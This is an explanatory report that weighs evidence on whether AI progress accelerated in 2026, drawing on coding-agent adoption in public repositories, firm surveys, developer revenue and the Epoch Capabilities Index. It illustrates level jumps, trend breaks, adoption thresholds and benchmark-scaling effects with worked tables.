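# Is AI progress accelerating? Agent adoption, benchmark records and real-world use as evidence

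## What would it mean for AI progress to accelerate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, mainly through large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, solve problems and write code. In 2026, many observers came to believe that the pace of improvement had increased.

Model releases in the winter and spring of 2026 gave some observers reason to think AI progress was accelerating. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and two months later it presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. "It feels like an acceleration," Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, though he thought it was too early to tell. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December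 and basically work since", in a passage that the software blogger Willison (2026) reposted in February. According to Montalenti, in *It's official*, millions of programmers were now coding with agents daily. By November, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* had reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

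These observations concern different things, and several of them would look much the same if progress had merely continued at its old rate.

### Agents, harnesses, benchmarks and the frontier

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. A coding agent, for example, opens a program's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for programming. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code for the turning point he saw in November 2025. A better harness can improve results even when the model is unchanged, so a programmer whose agent succeeds this year where it failed last year cannot tell from that alone how much the model has improved.

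A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to international law, and the score is the share of correct answers. Benchmarks differ in the conditions they impose. On WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Commercial coding agents work under far looser limits. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* points out that providers also trust, or cherry-pick, different benchmarks, which makes their agents hard to compare.

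The *frontier* is the best score that any model has reached up to a given date. It never falls, and it rises only when a new model sets a record. More frequent releases can make progress look faster even when the frontier is rising at the same rate. Suppose a developer used to release two models a year, each scoring 8 points higher than the last on some index, and now releases four, each 4 points higher. There are twice as many records, but the frontier still rises by 16 points a year. In one version of its analysis, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, draws a straight line between successive records so that more frequent releases are not mistaken for faster progress.

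### Four patterns of growth

People use "acceleration" for at least four patterns, which are easier to tell apart when applied to a single quantity, such as a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

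If a model has a time horizon of one hour and the horizon doubles every seven months, its successors reach two hours after 7 months and four hours after 14. The first doubling adds one hour, the second adds two, and the third adds four. Progress measured in hours therefore seems to speed up, even though the doubling time stays the same. The table continues the example from month 14 and compares this steady doubling with three other growth paths.

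| Month | Steady 7-month doubling | Single jump at month 14, then the old rate | 4-month doubling from month 14 | Each doubling after month 14 a fifth shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 13 hours | 10 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 32 hours | 45 hours | 34 hours |
| 35 | 32 hours | 64 hours | 152 hours | about 300 hours |

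The single jump is a *level jump*, a one-time gain after which improvement continues at the old rate. The models stay ahead of the old trend by a constant factor of two. In Todd's account, a developer may increase the computing power for one training run by an unusually large amount, which makes some abilities arrive earlier. If it cannot repeat such an increase at every release, progress returns to its earlier pace.

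The lead over the old trend keeps widening after the switch to a four-month doubling time. Month 14 is then a *trend break*, the date at which the slope of a fitted trend changes. In the last column, the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, from 7 months to 5.6, then to about 4.5, then to 3.6. All the doublings after month 14 fit into 28 months, so the formula gives an infinite time horizon at month 42. A real process would reach some limit first. Epoch AI still includes such a curve among the eight that it fits to the data, because the early part of the curve might describe the data well.

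At month 21, seven months after the change, the ranking in the table is the reverse of what it later becomes. The level jump gives the highest figure, 16 hours, and the shrinking doubling time gives the lowest of the accelerated paths, 10 hours, compared with 8 on the steady course. The four-month doubling overtakes the jump only a little more than nine months after the change. An observer with half a year of data after the change could easily mistake a temporary gain for a lasting one, or miss a lasting one altogether.

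Much of the argument about where AI is heading also depends on the difference between a faster rate and a rate that keeps rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes two conclusions: that AI will soon fully automate AI research and development (R&D), and that progress will then keep accelerating until it yields superintelligence. The second depends on a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort and so produces better models. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, each round of the loop has to boost progress more than the one before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even holding a constant faster pace requires increasing help from AI, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries faster.

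### Why the scale matters

On an ordinary chart of hours, all four columns of the table curve upwards, so it is hard to see which of them has changed its growth rule. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as the distance from 16 to 32. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, a level jump as a step followed by a parallel line, and a trend break as a kink. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the line keeps bending upwards.

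In the example, the line climbs by about 1.7 doublings a year before the break and three after it, so yearly growth rises from about 3.3 times to 8 times. Measured growth is similar. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. The post also predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Even a slope that stays steeper for two years can therefore be temporary.

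*Acceleration* in the strict sense is a lasting rise in the rate of improvement on a stated scale. The scale must be stated because the same progress can count as acceleration on one scale but not on another. On a logarithmic scale of hours, neither steady exponential growth nor a one-time jump in level counts as acceleration.

Many comparisons measure progress in points on an index instead of hours. Epoch AI's index, for instance, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. If the rule holds, a steady rise of 15 points a year corresponds to three doublings a year, so linear growth in points is exponential growth in hours. If the index rose twice as fast, by 30 points a year, the doubling time would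 fall from four months to two, and the time horizon would grow 64-fold a year instead of 8-fold. "Twice as fast" would be correct for the index but would badly understate the change in hours.

Percentages behave differently again, because they have a ceiling. Statisticians often model the chance of a correct answer with an S-shaped curve, as Epoch AI does for its index of mathematics benchmarks. The chance depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. If ability rises one unit at a time from two units below the difficulty to two units above it, the chance goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The gains are 15, 23, 23 and 15 percentage points, so a chart of these scores would show an acceleration followed by a slowdown, even though ability rose evenly.

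MMLU scores rose quickly and then levelled off. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score much above 93%. The small gains since GPT-4 reflect this ceiling and are poor evidence that models stopped improving.

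Capability has no natural scale. Hours are useful for estimating how much work an agent could take over, but someone comparing this year's rate with last year's will prefer a scale on which the earlier record is roughly a straight line. Anthropic faced the same choice in its safety policy. As Cotra reports it, acceleration counts as dramatic under the policy when AI is a plausible cause and overall progress runs at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. Both conditions require a baseline period, and determining whether the rate has doubled requires a scale.

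The date of the supposed break also matters. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that, with the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the rise on Anthropic's version of the index goes from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than a fourfold increase. Claude Mythos Preview followed only two months later, and over such a short period, a steeper slope and a one-time jump look almost the same on the chart.

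### The frontier, a single developer and ordinary work

"AI progress" could refer to the best models across the industry, one developer's models or AI's usefulness for ordinary work, and these can improve at different rates.

Combined benchmark indices and record time horizons are evidence about the frontier, to the extent that they cover models from every developer. Outsiders can usually track only the publicly released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that these models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Claims about the frontier therefore need to specify whether they include unreleased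 models, since the best model on sale may be months behind the best model in existence.

A single developer can speed up while the frontier keeps its pace. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year and a company that starts 10 points behind catches up in a year. Its models improve by 25 points, two thirds faster than the frontier, but the frontier moves no faster than it would have anyway. Todd raises this possibility for Anthropic, which had lagged on Epoch AI's index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is evidence about one developer. Its main estimate, for well-defined tasks, is about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models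 from other laboratories.

Usefulness in ordinary work does not necessarily rise in step with capability, partly because an agent may need to reach a certain level of reliability before it is useful. Fowler quotes Simon Willison's remark that models sometimes improve by a small amount that "tips across an invisible capability line", bringing many harder coding problems within reach. For example, if a job has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole job without error in about 35% of attempts. At 95% per step the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. An employer might have no use for the agent at 90% per step but rely on it daily at 99%. Karpathy's experience in December could reflect such a threshold, whether or not the underlying rate of progress changed. Fowler also offers a more mundane explanation, that the Christmas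 break gave busy people time to try the new models.

Usefulness can also lag behind the benchmarks. Lee observes that benchmark tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, whereas workplace tasks connect to other tasks, involve other people and have goals that change along the way. The evidence on usefulness comes from adoption figures, revenue and success rates on real assignments, and it is mixed even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on how the company's own researchers use agents, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

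## What does the rapid adoption of agents say about their capability?

In little more than a year, coding agents went from a novelty to a routine tool in much of the software industry, and the companies that sell them grew at rates few companies have matched. People rarely keep paying for tools that don't work, so this adoption is evidence that agents became useful. It is weaker evidence that models began to improve faster, because adoption also depends on prices, sales channels and habits.

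### Agents in public code

Public code offers the most detailed record of agent adoption. Programmers publish software in repositories, which hold a project's files and the history of its saved changes, or *commits*. Agents often leave marks in these repositories. An agent may sign a commit as co-author, and its user may add a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md with instructions that the harness loads at the start of each session. For *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest host of public code, for the marks of 63 agents. They kept only active projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 stars (bookmarks from other users). On 21 February 2026, 22.2% of these projects had such marks.

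This is a minimum, since users can switch the signatures off and keep the instruction files private. The researchers also made a high estimate. Among projects with agent files, whether published or only named in the project's list of files to keep private, just 61% also had signed commits. If signatures are missing as often elsewhere, correcting for this raises the 11.5% of file-less projects with signed commits to about 19%, and total adoption to 28.7%. When two of the researchers checked about 400 flagged items of each kind by hand, around 1% or fewer were clearly false positives.

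*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same team, put adoption at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. By early April 2026 the team's estimate had reached 26% to 33%. A little of the rise may come from a longer list of recognised agents. The measure also rarely falls, because a project counts as an adopter after one signed commit since January 2025, even if its owner tried an agent once and gave up.

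Adoption is much higher in newer projects. A follow-up paper, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found signs of agent use in 72% to 76% of them. The number of adopters rose steeply in early 2026 among both new and old projects, which fits the turning point that Karpathy and Fowler described. But the new projects are an unusual group. The researchers concede that a project that collects 100 commits within a few months is more likely to have used an agent. Many of the projects are themselves tools for coding agents, and one person created more repositories with signs of agent use than Microsoft did.

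Commit counts, which measure how heavily people use agents, have grown even faster. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) scanned more than 180 million repositories. Among the 315,426 projects with at least one AI-attributed commit between December 2025 and April 2026, the AI share of commits rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. Part of that rise comes from how the projects were selected, since a project that first tried an agent in February had no AI commits in December. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) counted 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier.

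Such totals depend heavily on how each agent signs its work. Claude Code accounts for 87% of the commits that Malo and colleagues found. OpenAI's Codex barely appears in commit counts, yet Khosravani and Mockus note that it leads by a wide margin in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review. When they searched for Claude Code's account name alone, they found only 3.3% of the commits that their combined methods found. Instruction files have a similar weakness. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of October 2026, cautions that finding a file shows only that the file exists, and that trends drawn from today's files omit deleted ones.

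### Firms that use AI

For the wider economy, the best source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It samples about 1.2 million businesses, each of which answers once every 12 weeks for a year, according to the National Academies. The Bureau at first asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that did rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, an economic research group. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording, because firms now reported uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had missed. Combining the two series would therefore show an acceleration that did not happen.

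Under the new question, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026) gives 19.8% for the period ending 3 May. The share grew by about 0.4 percentage points a month, slightly faster than the 0.3 under the old question, but its relative growth was slower, at about 2% a month compared with 4%. Neither comparison suggests that an unusually large number of firms started using AI in the winter when programmers reported their breakthrough.

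The survey could have missed such a wave, however, because it counts firms that use any kind of AI. A shop that drafts its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a bank with thousands of agents. Large firms are more likely to use AI, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that the share of firms using it rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. If large firms that already use AI multiplied their use of agents, the 18% figure would not change.

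Surveys by consultancies include more specific questions but are less trustworthy. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said that their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Nobody checked these answers against purchase records. US national accounts show no shift from buying software to building it up to 2025, but the data end before the surge of 2026.

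### What the developers earn

Developers usually report a *run rate*, the current pace of sales scaled up to a full year. By Anthropic's own figures, its run rate was $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, 2025) and passed $30 billion in April 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*, 2026). The latest figure, from a filing with the US securities regulator, is about $81 billion on 31 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

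OpenAI's revenue figures for 2026 come mostly from unnamed sources, and one was about $20 billion too high. In late September, Axios's sources put annualized revenue at almost $70 billion, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeated the figure. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) later put it at roughly $50 billion. Investors had applied OpenAI's reported growth of 70% to a baseline of $40 billion, which they had calculated using Anthropic's method. The two companies calculate annualized revenue differently, so comparisons between their figures are rough.

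| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $1 billion (company) | about $5.5 billion (press report) |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion (company) | |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion (company) | $21.4 billion (press report) |
| Late February to early March 2026 | over $19 billion (unnamed sources) | over $25 billion (press report) |
| April 2026 | over $30 billion (company) | |
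| May 2026 | over $47 billion (company) | |
| End of July to August 2026 | $65 billion (press report) | over $40 billion (unnamed sources) |
| September 2026 | | about $50 billion (press report) |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion (regulatory filing) | |

The table's other entries come from Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* (2026), Small's *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months* (2026), and Financial Express's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026).

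Figures for the coding products alone are scarcer. Anthropic said in September 2025 that Claude Code's run rate had passed $500 million and that its use had grown more than tenfold in the three months after full release, according to Banker.bg's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025). A month later an unnamed source put the run rate at nearly $1 billion, according to Newsmax. Daily use of Codex rose tenfold within about three months from early August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

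### Revenue as a benchmark

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A developer can tune a model to a public test more easily than it can persuade thousands of companies to pay for something that does not help them. Todd expects prices to be lower than the value customers receive, because free open models compete with the paid ones. Growing revenue would then mean that the models are becoming more useful. By his figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

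Todd acknowledges a weakness in this argument: the combined growth rate can rise even if neither company's does, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If Anthropic grew tenfold every year from the table's starting figure of $1 billion, and OpenAI grew 3.5-fold from $5.5 billion, their total would grow 4.5-fold in the first year, 5.7-fold in the second and 7.4-fold in the third. The first-year result is close to the actual figure for 2025.

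If the two companies had kept growing at the same constant rates from the end of 2025, their combined annualized revenue would have reached about $105 billion by the end of September 2026. The figures they later reported add up to about $117 billion, with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue scaled up to a year. This implies growth of about 6-fold a year, slower than the pace Todd saw early in 2026 but faster than in 2025. The changing mix accounts for a little less than half of the increase in the growth rate since 2025. The size of the remainder is uncertain, because growth would be about 7.5-fold a year if OpenAI's figure dates from the beginning of September.

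Todd also asked whether Anthropic would keep its tenfold pace once it was larger than OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's pace. So far it has slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) lists revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. The last figure comes from a meeting with investors, and Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026) gives a second-hand account of it. Growth fell from 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, or from about 37-fold to 4.4-fold on an annual basis. One slow quarter is weak evidence of a trend, though. Investors cut their forecasts for the end of the year to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Anthropic had passed that figure by the end of October, after what Ehsan's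 *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) calls a startling one-month surge.

Anthropic's slow quarter probably had little to do with the pace of AI as a whole. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi points to strong rival models, a lukewarm response to several of Anthropic's own models, and perhaps the season. OpenAI's revenue and its coding agent were growing quickly at the time. When customers switch between developers, one company's revenue depends on how it compares with its rivals, and only the developers' combined revenue has much bearing on the frontier.

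Revenue is also easier to inflate than Todd allows. Early in 2026, in a craze known as "tokenmaxxing", employees used as many tokens (the units of text that developers bill for) as they could. The Hindustan Times reports that companies then began to watch their bills and limit their engineers' spending. So for a while, part of the revenue came from people who spent their employer's money without much regard for the result. A small number of buyers also has a large effect on revenue. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), so policy changes at a few of them can move the total.

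### Why use can surge while capability rises steadily

Price is the simplest reason adoption can grow without a gain in capability. Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the tasks on the Aider coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. Many more people will buy the same ability at a 39th of the price, but a chart of record scores does not show this change. Cheaper computing cannot explain the surge of early 2026, though, because the rental price of AI chips rose by 30% in four months around that time, according to Todd.

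A better harness can also attract users even when the model hasn't changed, for example by letting the agent run a project's tests to find its own mistakes. But Robbes and colleagues regard the model as the largest influence on an agent's performance, which limits how much of the surge in adoption the harness could explain.

Sales channels and employers also affect adoption. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to the Hindustan Times, and sales, marketing and distribution took 19% of revenue, up from 10% a year earlier. Big technology firms that had spent billions on Anthropic's models have since pushed their staff to use in-house alternatives. Such a push raises the use of one agent and lowers that of another overnight, even though neither agent has changed. Use also spreads, more slowly,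 as people copy their colleagues. If every user of an agent wins over one colleague each quarter, use grows from 1% of a workforce to 32% in five quarters, even if the agent never improves.

Thresholds can produce the most abrupt surges. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and checking an agent's work on it takes 40. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the person redoes the task from scratch after every failure, delegation costs on average

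40 + (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes.

At a success rate of 0.6, delegation takes an average of 64 minutes, which is longer than doing the task alone. At 0.7 it takes 58 minutes and saves time. Delegation saves time when the success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time the person would need alone, which is two thirds here. Agents reach this threshold early on tasks that are easy to check and late, if ever, on tasks that are hard to check.

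Suppose a company has 100 kinds of task, 60 of which have a break-even point between 0.65 and 0.70, and the agent improves by five percentage points every quarter.

| Quarter | Success rate | Minutes needed for the 60-minute task | Kinds of task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 67 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 64 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 61 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 58 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 55 | 85 |

Use quadruples in the fourth quarter and then almost stops growing, though the agent improves at the same rate throughout. Someone who looked only at use would infer a breakthrough followed by a plateau. The benefit changes much less abruptly, since the task in the third column takes three minutes less each quarter.

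The other causes change the same break-even point. If a person's time costs a dollar a minute and each attempt by the agent costs $5, the break-even success rate for the 60-minute task rises from 67% to 75%. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is then not worth using until the price falls close to zero. A harness that presents test results clearly and cuts the checking time to 30 minutes lowers the break-even rate from 67% to 50%. In real workplaces, people also overlook errors and spend time writing instructions, but these complications only move the break-even point.

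### Why use can lag behind capability

Slow adoption can hide fast progress for much the same reasons. A cautious firm may require a person to approve each command before an agent runs it. If approvals raise the checking time in the example from 40 to 50 minutes, the break-even point rises to 83%, and an agent that improves from 70% to 80% is still not worth using there.

The contrast between old and new software projects suggests that adoption depends heavily on the user. In April 2026 the same agents were available to everyone, yet at least 72% of the new projects sampled by Robbes and colleagues used them, compared with at least 26% of the older ones. The gap is wide even allowing for the new sample's bias towards agent-built projects. Codebase size is probably not the main obstacle for older projects, since larger projects had adopted agents more often than small ones. Contributors to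 a new project can organise its tests, instructions and division of labour around an agent from the start, while those on an older project have to change habits they already share.

Firms also adopt technology on schedules set in advance. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that around 9% of US firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption matched those plans by the end of June. A model released that spring had little chance to change them. Supply can also limit use. Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain its growth of early 2026 because there was not enough computing power to meet demand. Nobody outside a developer can adopt an unreleased model. OpenAI withdrew the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra when the model failed the company's safety standards, so sales did not reflect that model's capability.

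Adoption is thus good evidence that agents have reached a minimum level of capability, but poor evidence of how fast they are improving. Customers who keep paying after they have seen the bills, and programmers who keep merging agents' work, show that agents are worth their cost on a growing range of tasks. In October 2025, Anthropic's internal best case for the end of 2026 was a run rate of $26 billion, according to Newsmax's unnamed sources, and the company had passed that by April 2026. Its managers knew more about the coming models than any outsider and still badly underestimated demand. An unexpected jump in capability would explain their error, but so would steady progress that made agents good enough for many tasks at about the same time. Distinguishing the two requires measuring capability directly, on tasks that stay the same while prices, harnesses and habits change.

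## Do combined benchmark scores show the frontier speeding up?

A single benchmark measures progress only over a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was far more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, a much easier test of common sense. Most tests go from too hard to too easy within a year or two, so measuring a trend over several years requires many of them. The paper's method combines results from different tests, and Epoch AI uses it to produce a regularly updated score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

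### How the index puts models on one scale

The method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

The slope determines how quickly the score changes around the 50% mark, where capability equals difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On the coding benchmark WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. If capability rose by a steady 15 points a year, the record would take a little over two years to rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and less than eleven months on ARC-AGI. A benchmark record can therefore rise that much within a year without any acceleration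 in capability.

Shared benchmarks make it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose an older model has taken only test X and a newer one only test Y, but a third model has taken both. For simplicity, assume both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | not taken |
| Third model | 80% | 20% |
| Newer model | not taken | 50% |

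Under the formula, a model that scores 80% on a test is 13.9 points above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 20% is 13.9 points below it. The third model scored 80% on test X and 20% on test Y, so Y is about 28 points harder than X. The older model is level with X and the newer one with Y, so the newer model is about 28 points ahead of the older one. With the older model at 120, the third is at 134 and the newer one is at 148.

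This comparison depends entirely on the third model. If its developer had trained it specifically for test X and it had scored 90% there, the newer model's estimated lead would grow to 36 points, even though neither of the other two models had changed. More links make the estimate more reliable. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

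Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers have to choose the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The current version of the index uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Neither version uses release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

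### The break of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The researchers kept the 17 that set a record and fitted two straight lines to their scores, joined at a break date. They tried 5,000 possible dates and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards.

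Two lines with a movable break always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers also used two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured two lines, with evidence ratios of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. In 2,000 random resamplings of the records, the first criterion favoured two lines about 90% of the time and the second about 80%. A speed-up is therefore likely, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for its size runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

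Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. On the published index's scale, their slopes are about 8 points a year before the break and 16 after. Both analyses use largely the same benchmark results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Data from before the break are also sparse. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scored 118.6, with an interval of 104 to 122. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with estimates for models from before 2023, although excluding them did not substantially change the conclusions.

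The usual explanation for the break is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared how well several kinds of curve predicted later data. For the ECI, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Epoch AI's update, with data as of 1 September 2026, puts the slope at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, the new line was already 4.7 points above the old one, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

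However, the best break date is five months before o1-preview's release, and even the end of its interval, 19 August 2024, is too early to match. The method probably explains part of the gap. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it cannot represent a jump in scores. Instead, the steeper line has to start early to reach the higher scores that follow.

Models without reasoning training had also begun to improve faster. In Epoch AI's September table, the frontier gained 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Over the next eleven months, models without reasoning training gained 10 points, up to GPT-4.5, or about 11 points a year. GPT-4's own score is uncertain, with an interval from 121 to 130. If its true score was near the bottom of that range, the earlier gain was larger and the speedup among these models was smaller. Epoch AI also notes that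 several changes happened within the same few months. Developers did more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power per answer, and benchmark scores alone cannot separate the effects of these changes.

The data also do not prove a sharp break, since a gradual acceleration in 2024 would produce much the same scores. The first analysis did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve. When Epoch AI later tried several accelerating curves, some of them also predicted the data well.

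The simplest reading is that the public frontier sped up around 2024, about when reasoning models appeared, and has roughly kept the faster pace since.

### The pace since GPT-5

GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI gave a score of 167 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026. That gain of 17 points in just under 13 months is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 to 15 that Epoch AI found since 2024.

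The table compares the main records with the straight line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models. The line's value for Astra is a projection, because the fit ends with Claude Fable 5.

| Record model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 150.1 |
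| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 152.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | | 165.3 |

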